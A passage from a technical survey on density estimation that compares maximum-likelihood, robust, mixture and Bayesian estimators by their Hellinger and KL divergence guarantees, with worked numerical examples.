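Sharp proofs of such rates use localisation, as in the fast-rate bounds for squared loss, and this requires log ratios with a limited range. The proofs limit the range by modifying the models within the argument, without changing the estimator. *PASTA* (2025), a paper on choosing which products to offer customers, mixes a fixed share of the true distribution into every model. The mixture's probability for any outcome is then at least that share of the true probability. If the original model has a higher likelihood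 than the true distribution on the sample, so does the mixture, because the logarithm is concave.

Yara and Terada (2024), in *Nonparametric Logistic Regression with Deep Learning*, apply van de Geer's version of this method to neural networks that output class probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities depend on $t$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, where $\beta=1$ means roughly that slopes are bounded. Ignoring logarithms, their rate for squared Hellinger distance is $n^{-\beta/(\beta+t)}$, and they prove that it is nearly the best possible. Ohn and Kim had earlier reached $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+t)}$, even in KL, but they assumed that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, $t=2$ and 10,000 examples, the two rates are 0.046 and 0.01. The rates differ because square roots magnify small probabilities. For example, moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes the square root by 0.01.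 If the true function is a composition of simpler functions, $t$ counts only the inputs of the hardest one, which may be far fewer than the network receives.

### Why the same estimator can fail in KL

Suppose a complication affects one patient in a thousand, and a hospital estimates its probability by maximum likelihood, which gives the observed frequency. Among 1,000 patients, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no cases, and the estimate is then zero. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the estimated one is then infinite, although the squared Hellinger distance between them is only 0.0005.

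With 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing no case is only 0.00005, but the average is infinite if any outcome with positive probability has an infinite value. Chen and colleagues use this example to show that the expected KL of the MLE can be infinite at every sample size. Requiring a bound to hold only with high probability does not help, because for every $n$ the class includes a coin that lands heads with probability $1/n$, and $n$ tosses of it often contain no heads.

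The failure is more common when a model predicts from inputs. Yara and Terada cite Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's lemma that expected KL is infinite for any class that includes all piecewise constant functions with two pieces. Such a function can isolate a small group of patients who happened to have the same outcome and predict that outcome with certainty.

For coins, an estimator that smooths the frequency solves the problem, but for some classes no estimator can. Compton and Li give the example of mixtures of two bell curves. The second curve may lie anywhere on the line, and its weight may be so small that the sample contains nothing from it. Any density the learner reports must become very small somewhere far out. Placing the second curve there makes the KL divergence arbitrarily large, while the squared Hellinger distance stays below the curve's weight.

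### Bounded ratios and the large-sample limit

If no model in the class underestimates the truth by more than a factor $W$, the conversion from squared Hellinger distance to KL costs only a factor of order $\ln W$. Chen and colleagues use a version by Yang and Barron, which for $H^2$ with the factor of one half reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le(4+2\ln W)\,H^2(p,q).$$

Together with the finite-class theorem, it limits the KL of a well-specified MLE to $(4+2\ln W)\ln(N/\delta)/n$. For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$:

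| Largest ratio $W$ | Limit on KL |
|---|---|
| $10$ | 0.0085 |
| $10^6$ | 0.031 |
| $10^{100}$ | 0.46 |

A ratio of $10^{100}$ is conceivable when the outcome is a whole text, because the ratios for each token multiply. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a study of learning to imitate an expert's recorded decisions, says that the need for a lower limit on the model's densities is probably inherent to KL.

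Chen and colleagues prove that a proper estimator cannot always avoid the factor $\ln W$. A simplified version of their construction uses two models. Suppose a fraction $1/(2n)$ of patients have a rare condition. One model assigns these patients a return probability of $1-e^{-b}$, the other assigns $e^{-b}$, and the two agree about everyone else. With probability at least 1/2, the sample contains no patient with the condition, and the learner has to guess between the models. For at least one of the two possible truths, it guesses wrong with probability at least 1/4 overall. When it does, its KL is about $b/(2n)$, where $b$ is roughly $\ln W$.

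Classical statistics gives a limit without any such factor. Near the truth, KL is approximately a quadratic function of the error in the parameters. In a regular, well-specified model with $d$ parameters, the random error of the MLE contributes $1/(2n)$ for each parameter, so for large $n$ the KL is typically about

$$\frac{d}{2n}.$$

For the logistic regression with ten weights and 10,000 examples, this is 0.0005. The finite-sample bound, with $H^2\le0.0105$ and $\ln W=5$, is 0.147, almost 300 times as large. Part of the gap comes from slack in the proof, and the rest arises because the bound must hold for every true distribution in the class.

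The $d/(2n)$ formula holds only after a burn-in, a minimum sample size that depends on the true distribution. For the complication that affects one patient in a thousand, the formula gives 0.0005 at $n=1{,}000$, where the KL is infinite 37 per cent of the time. At $n=100{,}000$ the sample contains about 100 cases, and the formula's value of 0.000005 describes the typical error fairly well. Chen and colleagues note that the burn-in usually grows with $\ln W$ or similar quantities, and their lower bound shows that it cannot be removed in general.

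### When the truth is outside the class

In a misspecified class, the MLE approaches the member with the lowest expected log loss, which is also the closest to the truth in KL divergence. For a finite class with bounded loss, the MLE's excess log loss over that member shrinks at rate $1/n$ if the central condition holds. If we know only that log loss lies between 0 and 5, uniform convergence bounds the excess by 0.23 for 1,000 models and 10,000 examples.

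The Hellinger proof also survives in part. Its union bound ran over the members of the class and never used the assumption that $p$ is one of them. The assumption entered only at the end, to make the sum of log ratios at most zero. Without it, the sum for the MLE is still no larger than the sum for any fixed member $q$. Averaging over training samples turns the latter into $n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, so

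$$\mathbb E\,H^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{\ln N+1}{n}+\frac12\min_q\mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

A version that holds with high probability has to allow for samples on which $q$ does unusually badly. Rohatgi and colleagues quote a bound of order $\ln(N/\delta)/n$ plus the smallest chi-squared divergence between the truth and a member of the class. The chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb E[p/q]-1$, is never smaller than KL and, like KL, can be infinite when the Hellinger distance is small.

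The member of the class closest to the true distribution in KL divergence can be far from it in Hellinger distance, even when another member is much closer. Suppose patients stay home with probability 0.69, return with probability 0.30 and die with probability 0.01, and the class contains two models. Model A gives the first two outcomes in the right proportion but assigns death probability zero. Model B assigns each outcome a probability of one third.

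| | $H^2$ from the truth | KL from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.005 | infinite |
| Model B | 0.146 | 0.435 |

One death in the sample gives A a likelihood of zero, so the MLE returns B. With 50 patients, the sample contains no death 61 per cent of the time and the MLE usually returns A. With 1,000 patients it almost always returns B, so the extra data make the Hellinger error about 29 times larger.

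Bounded ratios limit the damage. If the member closest in Hellinger distance never underestimates the truth by more than a factor $W$, the Yang–Barron inequality turns the last bound into

$$\mathbb E\,H^2(p,\hat q)\le\frac{\ln N+1}{n}+(2+\ln W)\min_q H^2(p,q).$$

Using Markov's inequality to get a guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ multiplies the right-hand side by $1/\delta$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for the MLE, the factor multiplying the best Hellinger error does depend on both $\delta$ and the lower bound on the densities. For sequence models, this factor also grows with sequence length, even when all the densities behave well.

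### Estimators that tolerate misspecification

Other estimators satisfy a bound of the form

$$H^2(p,\hat q)\le C\left(\min_q H^2(p,q)+\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the density ratios. The oldest method, due to Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé, is a tournament. For every pair of candidates, a test uses the data to decide which is closer to the truth. The test has to be robust, so that it gives the right answer whenever one candidate is several times closer than the other, even if neither is exactly true. Each candidate then gets a score, the distance to the farthest rival that beats it, and the candidate with the lowest score wins the tournament.

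Let $q^\circ$ be the best candidate and $D$ its Hellinger distance from the truth. If $q^\circ$ beats every rival more than $cD$ away from it, then the winner is within $(1+c)D$ of the truth. Under this assumption, the score of $q^\circ$ is at most $cD$, and the winner's score is no higher. A winner more than $cD$ from $q^\circ$ would have lost to it and so would have a score above $cD$. The winner is therefore within $cD$ of $q^\circ$, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality.

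Infinite classes need a finite cover, and Compton and Li point out that one may not exist even close to the truth. Near a single bell curve there are infinitely many mixtures with a small second curve, each in a different place. The ρ-estimators of Yannick Baraud and Birgé avoid this limitation. They compare $q$ with a rival $q'$ through a bounded function of the likelihood ratio, for example

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\left(\sqrt{\frac{q'(Y_i|X_i)}{q(Y_i|X_i)}}\right),\qquad\psi(x)=\frac{x-1}{x+1},$$

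and choose the $q$ for which the largest score of any rival is smallest. The function $\psi$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so one example can never decide the contest.

In the hospital with three outcomes, the ρ-estimator's score for Model B against Model A rises by 1 with each death, while under log loss it would rise by infinity. Each patient who stays home subtracts 0.18, and each who returns adds 0.02. The average per patient is $-0.109$, so with enough data the ρ-estimator picks A, the model with the smaller Hellinger error.

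Replacing $\psi(\sqrt x)$ with $\ln x$ would give the MLE. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so every $q$ has the same strongest rival, and the two-stage search reduces to a single maximisation. With a bounded $\psi$, both stages remain. A computer can check all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 candidates, but in a model with many parameters, each candidate requires a new search for its strongest rival, which is why Rohatgi and colleagues judge the ρ-estimator computationally impractical.

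Minimum-distance estimators take another route, which Yannis Yatracos introduced in 1985 for densities without an input $X$. The learner compares each candidate's probabilities with the observed frequencies on a fixed family of events, and chooses the candidate whose worst mismatch is smallest. The family consists of all sets on which one candidate's density exceeds another's. The total variation distance between two candidates is exactly the difference between their probabilities for such a set. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between a true probability and an observed frequency in the family, two uses of the triangle inequality give

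$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat q)\le3\min_q\mathrm{TV}(p,q)+2\Delta.$$

For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound make $2\Delta$ at most 0.058. When the class contains the true distribution, the Hellinger theorem for the MLE gives a bound of 0.045, so protecting against misspecification loosens the bound only slightly here. For infinite classes, the VC dimension of the family of events replaces the number of events.

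In June 2026 Compton and Li extended this method to Hellinger distance. The obstacle was that no single event captures the Hellinger distance between two densities exactly. Recent work by Bhatt and colleagues and by Pensia and colleagues showed that one event nearly does. For any $p$ and $q$, there is a threshold $\tau$ such that recording only whether $p/q\ge\tau$ preserves the squared Hellinger distance up to a factor of $50\log_2(4/H^2)$. Compton and Li therefore use all sets on which the ratio of two candidates exceeds some threshold. On each set $A$ they measure the mismatch between the candidate's probability $Q(A)$ and the observed frequency $F(A)$ by

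$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{Q(A)}-\sqrt{F(A)}\big)^2.$$

The square roots put rare and common events on the same scale. The frequency of an event of probability $P$ typically fluctuates by about $\sqrt{P/n}$, but the square root of the frequency fluctuates by at most about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, unless the event is so rare that it may not appear in the sample.

If the family of sets has VC dimension $d$, a refined version of the estimator has, up to a constant factor, a squared Hellinger error of at most

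$$\min_qH^2(p,q)+\frac{(d\ln n+\ln(2/\delta))\ln n}{n}.$$

The constants are large. For the simpler version of the estimator, the proof gives a statistical term of $38{,}400\,(d\ln(2n+1)+\ln(8/\delta))\log_2n/n$, whose leading constant Compton and Li did not try to optimise. With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term stays above 1, the largest possible value of $H^2$, until $n$ passes about 217 million.

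ρ-estimators already had the same statistical guarantees, up to logarithms, and the practical gain is speed. For mixtures of $k$ bell curves on a line, with any widths, Compton and Li fit a piecewise polynomial density to the observed frequencies of intervals. The computing time grows like $n\log^5n$, and when the true density is such a mixture, the squared Hellinger error is of order $k/n$, up to logarithms. They know of no earlier polynomial-time method that needs so few examples. The estimator is improper because the fitted density is not a mixture of bell curves.

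Robustness in Hellinger distance does not bound KL divergence. In the hospital example with three outcomes, the robust estimators return Model A, which assigns zero probability to an outcome that one patient in a hundred has.

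## Estimators with guarantees in KL divergence

Compton and colleagues proved that selecting a single model gives no useful KL guarantee in general. To see how, suppose two models agree that 999,999 patients in a million have no complication after an operation. One model gives all the remaining probability to complication A, and the other gives it all to complication B. A sample of 10,000 patients contains no complication 99 per cent of the time. A learner that must return one of the two models then has to guess, and a wrong guess has infinite KL divergence from the truth. An even mixture of the two models has a KL divergence of only 0.0000007 from the truth, whichever model is true.

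### The progressive mixture

The best-known estimator with a KL guarantee averages the predictions of all the models. Let the class contain $M$ models $q_1,\dots,q_M$. Give each the same weight at the start, and after each example multiply a model's weight by the probability it gave to the observed answer. After $i$ examples, the Bayes predictor is the weighted average

$$\hat q_i(y|x)=\sum_{j=1}^M w_{j,i}\,q_j(y|x),\qquad w_{j,i}=\frac{\prod_{t\le i}q_j(Y_t|X_t)}{\sum_k\prod_{t\le i}q_k(Y_t|X_t)}.$$

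Now test each predictor on the next example. The denominator of each weight cancels the numerator from the step before, so the product of all the predicted probabilities collapses:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n}\hat q_i(Y_{i+1}|X_{i+1})=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\prod_{t=1}^{n+1}q_j(Y_t|X_t)\;\ge\;\frac1M\prod_{t=1}^{n+1}q_j(Y_t|X_t)\quad\text{for every }j.$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the total log loss of the Bayes predictors exceeds that of the best single model by at most $\ln M$. Learning theorists call this excess the regret. The bound holds for every sequence of examples, even one an adversary chose.

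Randomness enters only in the next step. Example $i+1$ is new to the predictor $\hat q_i$, so the expected excess log loss of $\hat q_i$ over the truth $p$ is its expected KL divergence from $p$. By the chain rule, these divergences add up to the expected excess log loss on the whole sequence:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat q_i)\le(n+1)\min_j\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_j)+\ln M.$$

The final estimator $\bar q$ is the plain average of $\hat q_0,\dots,\hat q_n$. Since KL is convex in its second argument, the divergence of the average is at most the average divergence, and

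$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\bar q)\le\min_j\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_j)+\frac{\ln M}{n+1}.$$

The estimator needs only $n$ examples, because the $(n+1)$th appears only in the analysis. For 1,000 models and 9,999 examples, the last term is 0.0007. The proof doesn't require density ratios to be bounded or the class to contain the true distribution.

This estimator is called the progressive mixture, and turning a sequence of predictions into a single predictor is called online-to-batch conversion. Compton and colleagues trace the estimator to work by Andrew Barron in 1987. They credit the guarantee for arbitrary densities to Yuhong Yang and Barron, and independently to Olivier Catoni.

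### Smoothing and its price

A learner can also avoid infinite KL by mixing a small share $\alpha$ of a spread-out distribution $u$ into whatever model it selects:

$$\tilde q=(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,u.$$

Smoothing multiplies the probability of any outcome $y$ by at least $1-\alpha$, so it adds at most $-\ln(1-\alpha)$ to the log loss, which is about $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha=1/10{,}000$, the increase is at most about 0.0001 nats per prediction. Smoothing also gives every outcome a probability of at least $\alpha u(y)$. If there are $K$ possible answers and $u$ is uniform, the smoothed model therefore cannot underestimate the true probability of any answer by more than a factor of $K/\alpha$.

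Smoothing also raises the squared Hellinger distance from the truth by at most $\alpha$, so the earlier bound for maximum likelihood becomes a KL bound. In the well-specified case with 1,000 models, 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha=1/10{,}000$, the KL bound is 0.026 for a yes-or-no answer and 0.048 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Both are far above the progressive mixture's bound of 0.0007, but that bound holds only on average over training samples.

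For coin tosses, Bayesian averaging smooths the estimate without a separate step. With a uniform prior over the probability of heads, the Bayes predictor after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of adding one to each count. If a hospital sees no complications among 1,000 patients, the rule gives the next patient a risk of 1 in 1,002. The rule's expected KL divergence is at most $1/(n+1)$ for every true probability. The proof bounds KL divergence by the larger chi-squared divergence, whose expectation has a simple closed form here.

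The real line has no uniform distribution, so when answers can lie anywhere on it, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a $u$ with slightly heavier tails than the models. For a finite list of $M$ models, Compton and colleagues use the average of the list as $u$. With $\alpha=1/n$, any two smoothed models then differ by at most a factor of $2nM$ at every point, and smoothing increases the KL divergence by at most $2/n$.

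### Logistic regression and improper prediction

The progressive mixture is an improper estimator, since an average of models is usually not in the class. Logistic regression shows how much it can help to predict from outside the class. As in the earlier example, each input $x$ has length at most 1, but the weight vector $w$ can now have length up to $B$ instead of 5. A proper learner must use a single $w$ for all its predictions.

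Log loss is 1-exp-concave as a function of the predicted probability, which is why averaging probabilities works well. As a function of $w$, it is only $e^{-B}$-exp-concave, because the loss is nearly linear in the score $w\cdot x$ where the score is large. Its second derivative with respect to the score is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.0066 at a score of 5. Fast-rate bounds for proper learners that rely on this curvature are of order $de^B/n$ for $d$ weights and $n$ examples. With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, $de^B/n$ is 0.15 when $B=5$ and 22 when $B=10$.

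Better analysis cannot remove the problem for proper learners. Hazan, Koren and Levy proved in 2014 that a proper learner's worst-case excess log loss can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$ unless $n$ is exponentially large in $B$. Their result applies to misspecified problems, where no logistic curve is exactly right.

A mixture avoids this lower bound. Run the progressive mixture on the centres of the cover from the earlier example, which match the log probabilities of every $w$ to within $\varepsilon$. The expected excess log loss over the best $w$ is then at most

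$$\frac{d\ln(1+2B/\varepsilon)}{n+1}+\varepsilon.$$

With $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 9,999 examples, the bound is 0.0102 for $B=5$, 0.0109 for $B=10$ and only 0.0125 for $B=50$. The mixture of logistic curves can follow shapes that no single logistic curve can. The bound holds for every true distribution, whereas the earlier KL bound for maximum likelihood, which was 0.147 for $B=5$, required a well-specified class.

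Dylan Foster and colleagues made this point in 2018 with an improper learner whose excess log loss is of order $d\ln(Bn)/n$. The cover may have up to $10^{40}$ centres, too many to compute the full mixture, so practical versions sample from the weights instead. Mourtada and Gaïffas later removed the $\ln n$ factor for misspecified parametric models, using a predictor that needs no prior. For each possible answer to the new case, it refits the model with that answer added to the data and records the probability the refitted model gives it. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. For coins, it gives Laplace's rule again.

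### Guarantees with high probability

The progressive mixture's bound is an average over training samples. By Markov's inequality, the KL divergence of a well-specified progressive mixture is at most $\ln M/(n\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. That is acceptable for $\delta=0.05$ but hopeless for one failure in a million. In February 2026 Compton and colleagues found the best possible dependence on $\delta$ when the class contains the truth and density ratios have no limit. Up to a constant factor, the optimal rate for a list of $M$ models is

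$$\frac{\ln M\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The corresponding bound for Hellinger distance contains the sum of $\ln M$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$, so their product makes the KL bound weaker. An example shows why no learner can avoid this. Suppose patients have no complication with probability $1-\eta$, and each of the $M$ models assigns the remaining probability $\eta$ to a different complication. Let $(1-\eta)^n=\delta$, so that $\eta$ is about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. With probability $\delta$, the sample contains no complications and so cannot help the learner identify the true model. The learner must then give at least one of the $M$ complications at most $1/M$ of the total probability it reserves for them. If that complication is the real one, the KL divergence is at least $\eta\ln M$.

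The estimator that achieves the rate has three stages:

1. On the first half of the data, keep every model whose training log loss is close to the lowest. With high probability, the truth survives, and all the survivors are close to it in Hellinger distance.
2. Replace each survivor by an even mixture of itself and the average of all the survivors. No two of the new models differ anywhere by more than a factor $2M$. The smoothed version of the truth is at least half as large as the truth everywhere, so its small Hellinger distance implies a small KL divergence.
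3. On the second half, run a variant of the progressive mixture designed for models with bounded ratios.

The variant in the last stage mixes each candidate half and half with the current predictor before updating its weight. This creates slack in the regret bound, which offsets random fluctuations in the sum of log losses. Compton and colleagues state their results for ordinary densities, but the results also hold for conditional densities because the unknown density of the inputs is the same factor in every model and cancels from all the weights and ratios.

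For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the figures are:

| Limit on KL | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive mixture with Markov's inequality | 0.014 | 691 |
| Three-stage estimator | 0.042 | 0.14 |
| Lowest possible in the example above | 0.0021 | 0.0095 |

The second row uses the constants from the proof; the rounded constant in the theorem would make the limits about five times as large. The older method therefore still has the better guarantee at ordinary confidence levels, while the new estimator's is better when $\delta$ is very small.

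Plain Bayes averaging uses only the last predictor, $\hat q_n$, and it misses the optimal rate even with two models. Suppose a complication has probability 0.0007 and a rival model gives it probability zero. About one in a thousand samples of 10,000 patients contains no complications, and the weight of the true model then falls to about 0.001. The Bayes predictor therefore gives the complication about a thousandth of its true probability, and its KL divergence is 0.004. An even mixture of the two models would have a divergence of only 0.00013. Compton and colleagues show that the error of plain Bayes averaging over two models is of order $\ln^2(1/\delta)/n$. The progressive mixture does better, but any estimator that does not use $\delta$ and has the optimal expected error must sometimes have an extra factor of order $\ln\ln(1/\delta)$ in its error.

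If the truth may lie outside the list, a simpler estimator has a guarantee with an extra logarithm of $n$. It smooths every model with the average of the list and then runs the same variant of the progressive mixture. For $\delta\le1/2$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\min_j\mathrm{KL}(p\|q_j)+\frac{19\ln(2nM)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Whether the extra logarithm is necessary is an open question.

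Compton and colleagues also treat the harder case in which the truth is an unknown mixture of the $M$ listed densities. The optimal rate, again up to a constant, is

$$\frac{M+\ln M\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The hard part is choosing finitely many mixtures so that one of them is close to the truth in KL. Compton and colleagues did this with a geometric theorem. In any closed, bounded convex set of vectors with $d$ nonnegative coordinates, one can choose at most $2^{8d}$ points so that each vector in the set is at most 32 times some single chosen point in every coordinate. Applying the theorem to the mixture weights gives a finite list of mixtures, at least one of which never underestimates the truth by more than a factor of 32.

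The result settles the rate, but the proof's constant for expected KL is 11 million, which is too large for a useful numerical bound. With $M=10$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is 11,000. An older bound for the progressive mixture with a uniform prior over all mixtures is $M(1+\ln(1+n/M))/(n+1)$. It has an unnecessary logarithmic factor, but it gives 0.0079 for the same problem.

### Rich classes and Fano's inequality

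For a class such as all smooth densities, a cover again replaces the finite list. Yang and Barron (1999) obtain the upper bound in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence* by running the progressive mixture on a cover. If every density in the class is within KL divergence $\varepsilon^2$ of one of $N(\varepsilon)$ models, the expected KL is at most about $\varepsilon^2+\ln N(\varepsilon)/n$. At the critical radius $\varepsilon_n$, where $\ln N(\varepsilon_n)=n\varepsilon_n^2$, the two terms are equal and the bound is $2\varepsilon_n^2$.

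To show that no estimator can do much better, Yang and Barron turn estimation into a guessing game. Choose $M$ members of the class that are all at least some distance $s$ apart, let one of them at random generate the data, and ask which it was. An estimator with an error below $s/2$ would reveal the answer. Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can guess:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong guess}]\ge1-\frac{I+\ln2}{\ln M}.$$

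Here $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the identity of the chosen member and the sample. For example, with 1,000 members and 2 nats of information, the error probability of any method is at least 61 per cent.

The Bayes mixture from the upper bound also gives a bound on the mutual information $I$. For any fixed distribution of samples, $I$ is at most the largest KL divergence from a candidate's distribution of the whole sample to that fixed distribution. Taking the Bayes mixture over the cover as the fixed distribution gives $I\le\ln N(\varepsilon_n)+n\varepsilon_n^2=2n\varepsilon_n^2$. If the class contains $M$ separated members with $\ln M=4n\varepsilon_n^2+2\ln2$, every guess is wrong with probability at least $1/2$.

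For rich classes, the separation $s$ is usually of the same order as $\varepsilon_n$, so the two bounds match. If $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-r}$, the best possible rate is $n^{-2/(2+r)}$. The Hellinger and KL rates still agree up to logarithmic factors when densities may be zero or close to it. For classes with a few parameters, the argument is too coarse to make the bounds match, because it gives an upper bound of order $\ln n/n$ and a lower bound below order $1/n$.

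For conditional densities, Yang and Barron's method needs either a cover that works for all inputs at once or knowledge of the input distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues avoid both requirements by building the cover from data. Their estimator uses the inputs in half the sample to choose a finite list of models that covers the class in average Hellinger distance on those inputs. It then smooths each model slightly and runs the progressive mixture on the other half. Its expected KL divergence achieves the rate $n^{-2/(2+r)}$, up to logarithmic factors, for every well-specified class whose densities are bounded above, even if they are not bounded below. The exponent $r$ describes the growth of the cover on $n$ inputs. This cover can be finite even when no finite cover works for all inputs.

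For instance, the rate for yes-or-no answers, with inputs of any kind, is $D\ln^2n/n$, where $D$ is the pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to classes of probabilities. For a bell curve whose centre is a linear function of the input, with limits on the lengths of the input and the weight vector, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, even with infinitely many weights. The theorems are about rates, and their constants are too large for numerical use. For a class with $d$ parameters, the explicit bound contains a term above $100{,}000\,d/n$.

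Averaging also helps when no probability is near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues construct a class of rough functions with values between 7/16 and 9/16. The class contains the true function, which is 1/2 at every input, but the MLE still follows the noise too closely. At a roughness corresponding to $r=4$, the MLE's error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$, while their estimator's error shrinks at about $n^{-1/3}$. With 10,000 examples, these rates give 0.1 and 0.046, ignoring constants and logarithms.

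The MLE suffices when the functions are smoother and the densities are bounded. Li (2026), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps*, proves a KL guarantee for maximum likelihood over a class of invertible maps that turn the conditional density into a simple reference density. If the true density lies between two positive constants and has smoothness $\alpha>d/2$ in $d$ variables, counting both inputs and answers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average KL is at most a constant times $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}+\ln(1/\delta)/n$. The condition $\alpha>d/2$ corresponds to $r<2$, the range in which the MLE has the optimal rate.

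### Bayesian prediction and singular models

Most Bayesian statisticians would use the last predictor, $\hat q_n$, without averaging over earlier ones. In a well-specified model, this is often better. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives its expected KL divergence for large $n$ as

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat q_n)\approx\frac\lambda n.$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much of the prior lies near the truth. The prior probability of the parameters whose KL divergence from the truth is at most $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, these parameters fill an ellipsoid of width about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=d/2$ and the formula gives $d/(2n)$, as for maximum likelihood.

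In a singular model, many different parameters give the same distribution, and $\lambda$ can be smaller than $d/2$. Suppose the answer is normal with variance 1 and mean $ab$, and the true mean is zero. Every pair $(a,b)$ with $a=0$ or $b=0$ then gives the true distribution. The nearly right pairs form a cross instead of a small disc, and $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1. Neural networks have the same kind of redundancy. For example, when a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't matter. If the prior density is positive near a true parameter and the likelihood is smooth there, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$.

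Watanabe's formula is asymptotic, so it does not specify how large the sample must be for the neglected terms to be small. A finite-sample version would have to bound these terms for every true distribution in the class. It would also need a value or upper bound for $\lambda$, which depends on the unknown true distribution.

The progressive mixture gives a finite-sample bound from the same prior probabilities. Let $\Pi(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of parameters within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The telescoping argument works for any prior, and Yang and Barron attribute the resulting regret bound to Barron's earlier work. After averaging over sample sizes, the bound is

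$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|\bar q)\le\varepsilon+\frac{\ln(1/\Pi(\varepsilon))}{n+1}\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0.$$

For the model with mean $ab$, a uniform prior on $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, and 9,999 examples, choosing $\varepsilon=0.00005$ gives a bound of 0.00034. The asymptotic formula for the last predictor gives 0.00005. Part of the difference comes from averaging over sample sizes. If the predictor after $i$ examples has an error of $\lambda/i$, the errors add up to about $\lambda\ln n$, so their average is about $\lambda\ln n/n$.

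For some rich classes, the last predictor does have a rate that holds uniformly over the truth. Norets and Petterson (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials*, represent a conditional density as the normalised square of a polynomial series. Their prior covers the smoothness of the density and the number of terms as well as the coefficients. With $k$ inputs, one answer and smoothness $s$, the Bayes predictor has an expected squared Hellinger distance of order

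$$n^{-2s/(2s+k+1)},$$

which is the best possible rate, although the learner does not know $s$. For one input and $s=3$, the rate is $n^{-3/4}$, or 0.001 for 10,000 examples if we ignore constants. The theorem requires the true density to be smooth enough and to stay away from zero. It covers Hellinger distance but not KL.

### Bayesian prediction when every model is wrong

If the true distribution is outside the class, plain Bayes averaging can put almost all its weight on a bad model. Suppose the class contains two forecasts of the probability that a patient returns, 0.1 and 0.9, and half of all patients return. Each return multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecast by nine, and each non-return divides them by nine. Among 10,000 patients, the two counts typically differ by about 100, so the odds favour one of the forecasts by about $9^{100}$ to 1. The Bayes predictor is therefore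 almost exactly 0.1 or 0.9, with a KL divergence of 0.51, although an equal mixture of the two would have a divergence of zero.

The progressive mixture does better here because the model that best fits the data so far can change as the data accumulate. The mixture averages the predictions 0.1 and 0.9, weighting each by how long it was the better fit, and its expected KL is about 0.22 for large $n$. It is guaranteed only to perform as well as the best single model, whose KL is 0.51.

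Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a more troubling failure in ordinary regression. In their simulations, about half the data points had no noise and the rest were noisy, but the model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The model contained the correct regression function, which was zero for every input. Bayesian averaging over models of different complexity still put most of its weight on complex curves that predicted badly in squared error.

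This is consistent with the regret bound, which concerns log loss. An average of many bell curves with different centres can describe a mix of exact and noisy cases better than any single bell curve. Its log loss can therefore be low even when its mean is far from the regression function. The central condition for log loss with $\eta=1$ fails in such cases.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta<1$ before computing the weights, so each example changes the posterior less. They choose $\eta$ from the data by checking how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next example. In their simulations, this restored good predictions.

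## Bounds that charge for what the learner took from the data

KL divergence, used so far to compare a model's predictions with the truth, can also compare two distributions over hypotheses: the prior $\pi$, fixed before the data arrive, and the posterior $\rho$, from which the learner draws its hypothesis after training. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ is small if training changed the probabilities of the hypotheses only a little. It can bound the generalisation gap even for classes so large that bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous. Despite the Bayesian names, the prior need not express a belief, and the posterior need not come from Bayes's rule.

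### Description length

The union bound for a finite class gives every hypothesis an equal share, $\delta/N$, of the allowed probability of failure. The shares can also be unequal. If hypothesis $h$ gets the share $\pi(h)\delta$, and the weights $\pi(h)$ add up to at most 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every }h.$$

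The class can now be countably infinite. To choose the weights, we can give each hypothesis $h$ a binary name of $b(h)$ bits, with no name the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the sum of $2^{-b(h)}$ is at most 1, so we can set $\pi(h)=2^{-b(h)}$. Each bit of the name adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the numerator.

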